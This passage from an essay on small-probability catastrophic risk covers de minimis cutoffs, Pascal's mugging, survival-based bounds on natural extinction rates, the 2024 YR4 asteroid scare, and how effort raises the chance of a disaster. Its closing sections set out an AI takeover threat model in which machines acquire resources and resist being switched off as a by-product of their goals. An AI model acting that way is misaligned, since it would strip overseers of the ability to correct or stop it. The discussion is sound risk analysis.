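The largest figure is 200 billion times the smallest, so a person who calls a risk "too small to matter" tells us very little without naming a cutoff. A fixed cutoff also conflicts with Price's rule. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore possibilities below a cutoff are indifferent between a tiny risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a much worse one. This conflict matters a great deal with Buffon's cutoff but little with one as low as Monton's, because below Monton's even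 the death of everyone alive has an expected loss close to zero.

### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson reject every version of the cutoff, including vague ones and ones that vary with the circumstances. They argue that any cutoff would have to vary, because the same risk to each person causes more deaths in a larger population. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion looks safe to ignore among eight billion people, where it would probably never kill anyone, but it would kill about 100 million in a population of 10^20.

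But if the cutoff depends on how many people face the risk, the answer depends on which group is considered. Suppose a chemical gives each of 100 million people, living in 10,000 towns of 10,000, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each town council sees about a 1% chance that a resident will die and might reasonably call that negligible. If every council does so, at least one death is practically certain and about 100 are expected. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that officials should look at the whole population, now and in the future, together with all the other risks it will face. Nobody has the information to do that, and a cutoff was meant to spare people a full analysis.

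Their second objection applies only to cutoffs that tell people to ignore a risk completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the committee must regard the paints as equally good, which they plainly are not. By the same reasoning, the committee could turn down a safety measure that costs nothing. A defender of cutoffs can answer that people should use tiny risks to break ties. This solves the paint case, but Kosonen shows that the same kind of problem returns in more complicated cases.

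Risk specialists have defended the de minimis principle as a practical tool. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to two of them, Aven and Seif, who call it "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice. They have a point, since no regulator can analyse everything and officials need some way to set priorities. But officials can change a priority list when new information arrives, while a risk they have declared to be zero is easy to forget.

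Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue the principle by measuring how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. A win by any particular ticket in a huge lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this theory. Smith's theory would be hard to apply to a new technology, because people have no record of its normal behaviour to judge a failure against.

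Anyone can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. A 1% chance of catastrophe over a century, spread evenly over 36,500 days, is about 1 in 3.65 million per day, and we could divide it again by cause. Every piece is below one in a million, even though the total risk is still 1%. Kosonen discusses a fix that treats outcomes of equal value as one outcome, which recombines the days and causes. Another fix is to rank all outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two extreme ends, so that a catastrophe is ignored only if the combined probability of all outcomes at least as bad is below the cutoff. But *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from the fact that some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which a sensible person would ignore, so a defender of the cutoff always needs a way to identify the cases where ignoring improbable outcomes is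 harmless.

Kosonen's main worry is that people who use a cutoff will pay to avoid their own later choices. Suppose Anna ignores any probability below one in 10,000. She has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of reaching a point where she can choose either a good prize for certain or a coin flip for a far better one, and once there she would choose the coin flip. At the start, however, her chance of winning the better prize is only 0.75 in 10,000, which she treats as zero, while her chance of getting the certain prize if she plans to choose it is 1.5 in 10,000, which still counts. She will therefore pay a small fee now to commit herself to the certain prize, though she could get it free by choosing it later. The case is artificial, but it shows that a risk can go from ignorable to important merely because someone assesses it later.

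The objection that matters most for global catastrophes is that people who each ignore small probabilities may fail to prevent a disaster they could have prevented together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 50,000 systems and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, firing them all gives a more than 99% chance of stopping the asteroid. But if every operator ignores a chance that small, nobody fires. The operators can avoid this by considering what they might achieve as a group. The right action for each of them then depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and cannot influence one another. Kosonen regards this as a drawback of the view.

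### Pascal's mugging

Never ignoring a small probability creates the opposite problem. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10^18. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, which is more than the one day the money is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

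Pascal can sensibly refuse the mugger if his belief in a promise shrinks faster than the promise grows, because then no offer is large enough to persuade him. Earlier in the dialogue, he gives one chance in a thousand that the mugger would repay him ten times over, but a much lower chance that the mugger would repay him two thousand times over. The mugger gets round this defence by having Pascal name the probability that the mugger can and will deliver on any promise at all, before saying how much he promises.

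The comparison with Pascal's wager fails because eight billion lives are a finite loss. That reply doesn't work against the comparison with Bostrom's mugger, who deliberately offers only finite rewards. The mugger needs a stake that he can raise as high as he likes. The number of people now alive is fixed, but someone who also counts all the people who might ever live comes much closer to having such a stake.

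*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows why it is hard to escape both troubles at once. In its example, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 0.999². Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies shortly afterwards.

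Beckstead and Thomas argue that he has three options, all unattractive. He can be reckless and defend choosing the final ticket. He can be timid and refuse some swap, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however great, would justify a tiny loss of probability. Or he can hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. They find the same three options when the outcomes are bad.

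A fixed cutoff is a form of timidity. If Anna's cutoff were one in a million, she would choose a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth over a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Another timid approach puts an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point additional lives add almost nothing. Kosonen notes that saving some large number of people for certain would then be better than a near-certain chance of saving any greater number, however large. No one has found a rule for tiny probabilities that avoids every conclusion of this kind.

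### One per cent and 10^-20

Most of these puzzles do not arise at ordinary probabilities. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average. Some donors would still prefer the first, but nobody would accuse the second of exploiting them with a huge payoff at a tiny probability.

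For an event that would kill eight billion people, a probability of 1% gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a probability of 10^-20 gives an expected loss of 0.00000000008 lives. We can dismiss the second risk by comparing expected losses, without a special rule for small probabilities. For its expected loss to reach 80 million, 8 × 10^27 lives would have to be at stake, a billion billion times the number of people alive today. Anyone who asks us to act on a probability of 10^-20 must appeal to enormous numbers of future people, which resembles the mugger's appeal, but someone who believes the probability is 1% can make the case from the people already alive.

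The 1% estimate is also easier to check than the 10^-20 estimate. If the 1% is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives. But it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish 10^-20 from 10^-15 or 10^-30, even though the first of those alternatives is a thousand trillion times the second. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* uses this as a reason to assign some very improbable outcomes a probability of zero, since our evidence is too coarse to give them a definite probability. This is a better defence of cutoffs than Buffon's, but it does not extend to a risk of 1%, which is a hundred times Buffon's limit and higher than every other figure in the table.

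Whether concern about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging thus depends on the probability estimate. Even the lower of the two forecasts that Carissa Véliz had in mind, a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century, is 38 times Buffon's limit. Someone who puts the chance at 10^-20 can fairly call the concern a mugging, but must first defend that figure against people who give much higher ones. The answer is less clear for probabilities between one in a billion and one in a million. At those odds, an event that would kill everyone has an expected loss of between 8 and 8,000 lives, which may or may not justify the cost of preventing it.

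The charge of Pascal's mugging is sometimes about the chance that a particular action will prevent the catastrophe, rather than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) updates the dialogue with a stranger in a pub who appeals to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. *Summary*, a post about one of Kosonen's papers, reports her estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $1,000 has only one chance in 100 billion of making the difference. The cost per expected life is the same for the donor and the whole programme, yet only the donor's gift looks like a mugging. As in the asteroid problem, judging the programme as a whole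 seems more sensible. The estimate is a guess, however, and nobody has measured what a billion dollars of such work achieves.

High probability estimates need defending as much as low ones do. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to the habit of assigning a "nontrivial" probability to a claim and then relying on the size of the stakes to justify concern. It quotes the philosopher Yetter-Chappell, who writes that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the expected stakes high. The arithmetic is right, but 1% is a strong claim about most things anyone can imagine. If we assigned it without evidence to each of a hundred independent catastrophes, our estimates would imply a 63% chance of suffering at least one.

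## What does humanity's survival so far say about dangers that humans create?

People have survived on Earth for at least 200,000 years, which is some of the best evidence we have that natural dangers are unlikely to drive us extinct. If asteroids, volcanoes and diseases had a high chance of killing everyone each year, our ancestors would almost certainly not have lasted so long. But this evidence only covers dangers that our ancestors faced, and they had no nuclear weapons or AI.

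### How survival limits natural risk

If natural hazards have the same probability p of ending humanity every year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − p)^200,000. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this relationship to work out how large p could be.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
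|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10^87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 485 million |
| 1 in 14,500 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 870,000 | About 79% |

The upper limit we put on p depends on how much luck we are willing to believe humanity had. For small p, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, (1 − p)^200,000, is almost exactly e^(−200,000p). If we rule out one-in-a-million luck, we set e^(−200,000p) equal to one in a million and get p = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,500. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round this to 1 in 14,000 and are nearly certain that the true risk is lower. If we rule out only luck rarer than one in ten, we get p = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000, a limit they hold with modest confidence.

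If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,500, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be one in a million. The chance that the risk is that high is a different number, because it also depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who initially thought that a risk of 1 in 14,500 and a risk of practically zero were equally likely should now favour the lower one by a million to one.

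A longer record gives a tighter limit. A fossil from Morocco may push the origin of our species back to 315,000 years ago, which lowers the limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. This last figure needs more caution because it is based on the survival of the whole genus, and several human species died out during that time.

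The method is useful because it covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of. Its results also fit other evidence. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but people survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

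Even so, survival alone cannot show that natural risk is negligible. With eight billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 means an expected loss of about 92,000 lives a year. The true risk may be far lower, but we need to study the hazards themselves to know that. It is also a mistake to start every estimate from a base rate of zero, since 200,000 years without extinction would be nearly as likely with a small yearly risk as with no risk at all.

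### Only survivors can look back

If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to notice. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that their ancestors survived, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

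Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters. They assumed that humans can study their own past only after some further development, such as language or science, and modelled how long it might take. If the development happens by chance at a steady rate, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the development is, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 by a factor of less than two. The effect is small because anyone who survived in a very dangerous world would have had to develop quickly. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and science normally takes a million years to appear. The few populations that reach it will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so they will look back on a history much shorter than 200,000 years.

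The limits fail if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to develop and can hardly ever develop sooner. Everyone able to look back would then see a long record of survival, even in a very dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in 485 million (they say one in 200 million, but the correct figure strengthens their point). This explanation of our survival works only if an early start to science was even less likely than that. Yet people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

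Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She learns how long humans have survived and concludes that their yearly risk of extinction is low. Jack, a human, knows the same facts. He could never have discovered that humanity had died out, but Thomas argues that this is irrelevant, because what we should believe depends only on the evidence we have.

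Thomas also thinks the corrected calculation is mistaken. It assumes that humans survived long enough to look back, and then uses the length of their history only for what else it shows about the risk. But surviving that long is itself evidence that the risk is low. When Thomas includes this evidence, the correction becomes the same constant for every value of p, so it cancels out and the calculation gives the original limits again. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also concludes that simple historical frequencies are probably adequate, although its author suspects the reasoning may be flawed.

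Thomas expects people to dispute his assumption that ordinary reasoning about chance still works when the outcome affects how many people exist. The dispute makes little practical difference to estimates of natural risk, because most of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' corrections are small.

### A 3% chance of an asteroid impact

Although natural extinction is improbable, people watch for natural hazards and respond to small chances of much smaller disasters. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide. It could have devastated a city but did not threaten humanity as a whole. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observatories, announced a 1.3% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December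 2032* (2025) warned that an impact, somewhere between the eastern Pacific and South Asia, could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

The agencies had already agreed what to do at different probabilities. IAWN warns governments about any asteroid wider than about ten metres that has more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a separate group of space agencies that plans missions to study or deflect asteroids, takes up a case at the same probability if the asteroid is wider than 50 metres. According to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (SMPAG, 2025), the group met in early February, decided it was too soon to act and agreed to keep monitoring the threat. IAWN (2025) planned another formal notice if the chance passed 10%, the agreed level for starting preparations on the ground.

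The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8% and that observations from the Very Large Telescope halved it the next day. By 23 February the chance was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

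This rise and fall is normal. If the asteroid might pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long, and the Earth is somewhere on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Once observations shorten the line so much that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

By then astronomers had begun to worry about the Moon, because the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting it on the same date. They expected to lose sight of the asteroid until 2028, but they were able to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres. In May, AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reported a refined distance of 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800,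 and ruled out a collision with the Earth in the next hundred years.

Astronomers could reasonably give the asteroid a 3% chance of hitting even though it was always going to miss, because the figure described how little they knew about its path. They responded by finding out more, which cost far less than a mission to deflect it. People can also learn more about a new technology by studying it, but they cannot settle whether it will cause a catastrophe as astronomers could with the asteroid, because much depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

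### Why the limit does not cover recent dangers

The limits on natural risk apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for just 81 years. If we again reject only risks that would have given us less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long, we can rule out yearly extinction risks from nuclear weapons above about 1 in 36. For a technology that is ten years old, we can rule out only yearly risks above about 1 in 5. Even these weak limits assume that the danger has been constant, but the number of nuclear weapons has changed enormously, and AI systems today can do far more than those of ten years ago.

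Humanity's long survival does not show whether the newer dangers are large or small, so anyone who believes they are small needs another reason. There is one for some physics experiments, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without catastrophe. We have no comparable natural evidence about nuclear war or advanced AI.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are well above their limits, but they admit this is much more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, a one-in-three chance of war means a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, which is more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000. Both numbers are guesses, though, and if only one nuclear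 war in 100,000 would kill everyone, the chance of extinction falls to 1 in 300,000.

Human activity can also make a natural danger worse. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Even so, given these limits, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

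### Ord's comparison and a reply

One of the three, the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural hazards have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts the chance from all hazards together at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. By these estimates, human activity is more than 1,600 times as dangerous as nature. He gives advanced AI that does not share human aims about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, and engineered pandemics about a one in thirty chance.

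Humanity's survival record supports his estimate of natural risk fairly well, since a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 1 in 8,700 over a century. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are his own judgement, and no record of similar length supports them.

A critic of the book argues that Ord greatly overestimates both. If about 7,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to recover, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to prevent that. Ebola, among the deadliest diseases that spread between people, kills about 90% of those it infects. Europe did not collapse when the Black Death killed up to half the population in some places. Somebody would also have to want such a pathogen, make it, test it without getting caught, and defeat quarantines and new medicines. On AI, the critic points out that experts have often predicted progress badly. In the 1950s and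 1960s, for example, they expected far too much.

The argument about pandemics is persuasive as far as extinction goes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also stresses that a catastrophe would have to eliminate people across a very wide range of environments, though it predicts that new technology will make more devastating weapons possible. But the obstacles are not independent, because a group skilled enough to design such a pathogen would also be better than most at designing one that resists medicines. The poor record of AI forecasts makes Ord's number less certain but does not show that it is too high, because experts can predict progress too late as well as too early.

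The critic mainly objects to Ord's claim that our time is uniquely and unsustainably dangerous, which depends on the risk being very high. But the risk could be much lower and still exceed the risk from natural hazards. If Ord's estimate of the total risk were a hundred times too high, the risk this century would be one in 600, still about 17 times his estimate for natural hazards.

### Disasters that did not happen

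Someone who doubts these warnings can choose another reference class, past predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Steven Pinker appeals to the failure of such predictions in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists warnings about nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, and observes that civilisation is still here. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* describes an even broader reference class from Ryan Briggs, which includes predictions that gods would end the world.

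This record of survival counts more against confident predictions of disaster than against predictions that give it a small chance. Suppose that over the years people had made 50 separate predictions of the end of civilisation, giving each a 10% chance of coming true. If those figures had been right, civilisation would have had only about a 0.5% chance of surviving all 50, so we could conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated. But if they had given each prediction a 1% chance, civilisation would have had about a 61% chance of surviving, and its survival would hardly count against them.

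The reason each disaster did not happen also matters. A warning may have been wrong from the start, or people may have acted on it in time, as programmers did with the Y2K computer bug. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) looks back at what became of many of these dangers, which worried him when he was young. The table sorts several of his examples, most of which threatened great harm but not extinction.

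| Feared disaster | What happened | Was the warning wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass starvation from overpopulation | Birth control, city life and better food production largely removed the danger | Partly wrong and partly averted |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Governments largely dealt with it through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol | No, people averted it |
| Acid rain | Concern faded, for reasons Nielsen only partly understands | Unclear |
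| Large-scale nuclear war | It has not happened, but Nielsen thinks we only just escaped it | Not yet known |
| Severe climate change | It is under way, though Nielsen expects less harm than many people feared | Not yet known |
| "Grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit | Nobody has built them | Untested |

Overpopulation is the sceptic's best example. Many people in the 1970s thought disaster was practically unavoidable, and Nielsen concludes that pessimists often mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that an AI catastrophe is certain. But the solutions came from people who developed better crops and contraceptives, so the example doesn't support the idea that such problems go away if everyone ignores them. The ozone layer doesn't support it either, since governments had to restrict the chemicals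 that were destroying it.

Nielsen long hoped that unexpected progress would make his worries about superintelligence obsolete too, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse. He may be wrong, as earlier pessimists were, but their failed predictions cannot show whether he is, because the warnings about superintelligence concern a machine that does not exist yet. The warnings about grey goo are also untested, but hardly anyone has tried to build it, while Nielsen notes that many able and powerful people are pushing very hard to build superintelligence.

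## How does trying to build something change the chance of disaster?

Hardly anyone has tried to build grey goo, so its absence tells us little about what would happen if thousands of engineers set out to make it. Let T mean that many people are trying to bring some event about. The overall chance of the event is then

P(event) = P(event | T) × P(T) + P(event | not T) × P(not T).

A record from years in which nobody tried is evidence about P(event | not T). Once we know that people are trying, P(not T) is 0, so that term drops out of the sum and the record is of little use for estimating P(event).

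Trying to bring about an outcome can leave its probability unchanged or change it greatly. If a thousand people wish for a coin to land heads, the chance of heads is still one half. But no steel bridge has ever formed across a river by itself, while engineers who set out to build one nearly always succeed. Effort helps most when people can tell whether they are getting closer. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, so a random setting has one chance in 10,000 of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a person needs at most 40 tries.

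### Two factors

People who are trying to build a machine are not usually trying to cause a disaster with it. For a disaster that can happen only once the machine exists, the earlier formula becomes

P(catastrophe | T) = P(built | T) × P(catastrophe | built, T).

Effort directly changes the first factor, but the second needs a separate argument. The second factor also includes T because the builders' care or haste can change how dangerous the result is.

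The numbers in this table are invented. They concern a hypothetical microscopic machine that copies itself and digests spilled oil, and that could wipe out humanity if it escaped. Each entry is the chance that somebody builds the machine within 50 years multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it exists.

| Who is trying | Chance that it gets built | Overall risk if the second factor is 1 in a million | Overall risk if it is 1% | Overall risk if it is 20% |
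|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| A few laboratories | 5% | 1 in 20 million | 0.05% | 1% |
| A large industry | 60% | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.6% | 12% |

While nobody is trying to build the machine, we can ignore the danger whatever the second factor is, because even the worst figure in that row comes to fewer than two expected deaths among eight billion people. Once a large industry is trying, the risk may be anywhere from 1 in 1.7 million to 12%, and only an estimate of the second factor can narrow that range. Someone who was right to dismiss the danger before the work began would need a new reason to dismiss it afterwards.

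There is also a limit to how much further effort can raise the risk by making the machine more likely to be built. If the chance of building it is already 60%, raising that chance to 100% would increase the overall risk by only two thirds, if the second factor stays the same. At that stage, people who disagree about the risk must disagree mainly about the second factor.

### From Oklo to Chicago

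Nuclear fission is a good example because it has happened both with and without human effort. In 1972, the French physicist Francis Perrin was puzzled by uranium ore from a mine at Oklo in Gabon because it contained slightly too little uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. The missing atoms had split about two billion years earlier, in a chain reaction that started by itself. Gil (2018) describes the discovery for the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Meet Oklo, the Earth’s two-billion-year-old only known natural nuclear reactor*. Scientific American's *Nature's Nuclear Reactors* counts seventeen natural reactors at Oklo and Bangombé, in the same region, while La Radioactivité's *Nature at work over the last two billion years* counts sixteen at Oklo, which ran for several hundred thousand years.

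Uranium-235 decays faster than the rest of the element. It made up more than 3% of natural uranium when the Gabon reactors ran but makes up about 0.7% today, so a natural reactor could hardly form now.

On 2 December 1942, only four years after the discovery of fission, a team in Chicago started a nuclear reactor, and hundreds of reactors run today. A statistician in 1932 who knew the geological record could have put the chance of a reactor starting that century at less than one in 45 million, because the Earth is about 45 million centuries old, we know of only one region where reactors started naturally, and the ore had weakened since then. That would have been a reasonable estimate for natural reactors, but it left out the possibility that people would try to build one. The Chicago team got round the weakness of natural uranium by placing it among blocks of very pure graphite, which slows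 neutrons down without absorbing many of them.

The natural reactors in Gabon are also a poor guide to the second factor, because people built something quite different. The natural reactors' output averaged about 100 kilowatts, according to Scientific American, while a commercial plant produces about 1,000 megawatts, 10,000 times as much. People also built atomic bombs, which have never occurred naturally.

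A sceptic can fairly say that power reactors have turned out to pose little risk of global catastrophe. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were terrible, but neither came close to killing a large share of humanity. Fission is strong evidence that effort can make an extremely improbable event routine, but we cannot infer from it that the next thing people build will cause a global catastrophe.

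### "The merest moonshine"

People who warn against dismissing AI often tell a story about two physicists, Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard. In the version in Russell's slides, Rutherford declared on 11 September 1933 that anyone looking for power in the atom was "talking moonshine", and Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

The first half is accurate, apart from some doubt about the wording. Rutherford spoke that day to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report printed in *Nature* five days later, paraphrases him as warning people who hoped for power from changing one element into another that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable sent from London on the day of the speech and printed in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, also has the word "moonshine", but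 in a different sentence. More importantly, later accounts disagree about whether Rutherford was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available, in which case he was right, or believed that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use, in which case he was wrong.

The date of Szilard's idea is less certain. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates it to 12 September, after he had read about the speech in *The Times*. Decades later, Szilard was unsure which month Rutherford had spoken, but he remembered reading about the speech in the newspapers and having the idea while crossing a London street.

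Rutherford had a good reason for his pessimism. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing charged particles at them, and most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. If an atom released two neutrons each time it absorbed one and split, those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight, without anyone firing more particles. After 80 doublings, the number would be about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford was right about the known method, but he could not account for one that nobody had thought of yet.

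But Szilard did not know of any element that would behave this way. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium, but beryllium did not work. In a Web of Stories recording, a colleague recalls that Szilard came to Washington after hearing about uranium fission and explained that uranium might do what beryllium had not. The American Nuclear Society account, which describes the concept as working the first time anyone tried it, omits the failure with beryllium.

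The popular version makes the change look too sudden. For five years after 1933 there was hardly any organised effort. Szilard thought £2,000 would pay for a test of all 92 elements, but few physicists were interested. The chemists and physicists who discovered fission in 1938 were not looking for a source of power. A large project began only after that discovery, and it succeeded within four years. With AI, it is unclear whether researchers already have the equivalent of fission and mainly need money and engineering, or are still in Szilard's position in 1933, with a plausible idea and a missing ingredient.

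### Efforts that fail

Szilard is easy to remember because he succeeded, but other inventors spent centuries trying and failing to build perpetual motion machines. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining their designs. A machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate conservation of energy, so P(built | T) is zero however many people try.

Fusion powers the Sun, so generating electricity from it breaks no law of nature. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, yet no power station sells electricity from it. This delay suggests that progress is slow, but it doesn't show that fusion power will never come. If each year of work had a 2% chance of success, there would still be about a 24% chance of failing for 70 years in a row, and about an 18% chance of succeeding in the next ten.

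Fusion also shows that releasing energy can be much easier than controlling it. Physicists set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but they are still working on a reaction steady and cheap enough for a power station.

A machine that outperforms people at nearly everything seems more like fusion than perpetual motion, because no known physical law forbids it. Russell criticises a 2016 report by a group of AI researchers, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, for saying that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. He found no argument for this in the report and asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compares the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

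He is right that the claim that superhuman AI is impossible is very hard to defend. But his comparison also helps the sceptics, because decades of well-funded cancer research have not produced a general cure. A sceptic can accept that superhuman AI is possible and still argue that building it will take a long time. That argument concerns P(built | T) over a particular period, and signs of faster or slower progress should change the estimate.

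### Whether anyone is aiming at the harm

The builders' purpose affects how we should treat the second factor. When they intend harm, their effort raises both factors. The designers of an atomic bomb, for example, work to make the bomb exist and to make it destructive. The same applies to someone who deliberately tries to cause a catastrophe with AI, although that is misuse rather than an accident.

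Harm can also be a by-product of pursuing another aim. People burn coal for energy, and the Soviet Union built the reactors at Chernobyl to make electricity. In such cases effort raises the first factor, but the builders have a reason to lower the second, because an accident can ruin the project. Russell reports that the nuclear industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it did just before Chernobyl. But engineers who concentrate on preventing breakdowns will miss harm like that from coal, which warms the planet even when a power station works perfectly.

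Sometimes the harm is unrelated to the effort. Building more nuclear reactors doesn't make an asteroid impact more likely, so the size of the nuclear industry is no reason to worry about asteroids.

Nobody intends an AI accident, so the dispute is about whether a catastrophe would be a by-product of the work or unrelated to it. Russell thinks it would be a by-product, caused by machines working as designed. Acquiring resources and staying switched on help a machine whatever its goal, so nobody has to build in a desire for either. He adds that the benefits of AI are no reason to ignore the danger, because without them nobody would be working on AI and there would be nothing to fear.

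Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker see a much weaker link between building more useful machines and a takeover by them. Russell quotes LeCun as saying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker thinks people who fear a robot takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. If they are right, engineers could spend decades making machines more useful without making a takeover more likely. Russell's reply works well against LeCun's point about self-preservation, which helps a machine achieve almost any goal, but not against his point about jealousy, which helps with very few.

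The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a different objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals we gave it would understand the trouble it was causing us. Russell answers that a machine could understand the trouble and still have nothing in its objective that counted against causing it. He relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For instance, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

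Russell has the stronger argument in this exchange, since knowing that an action hurts people is different from having a reason to avoid it. But the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible. The size of the second factor depends on which goals machines acquire when engineers try to give them good ones, and on how much a machine with slightly wrong goals could do before anyone stopped it.

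### Could asteroid defences make impacts more likely?

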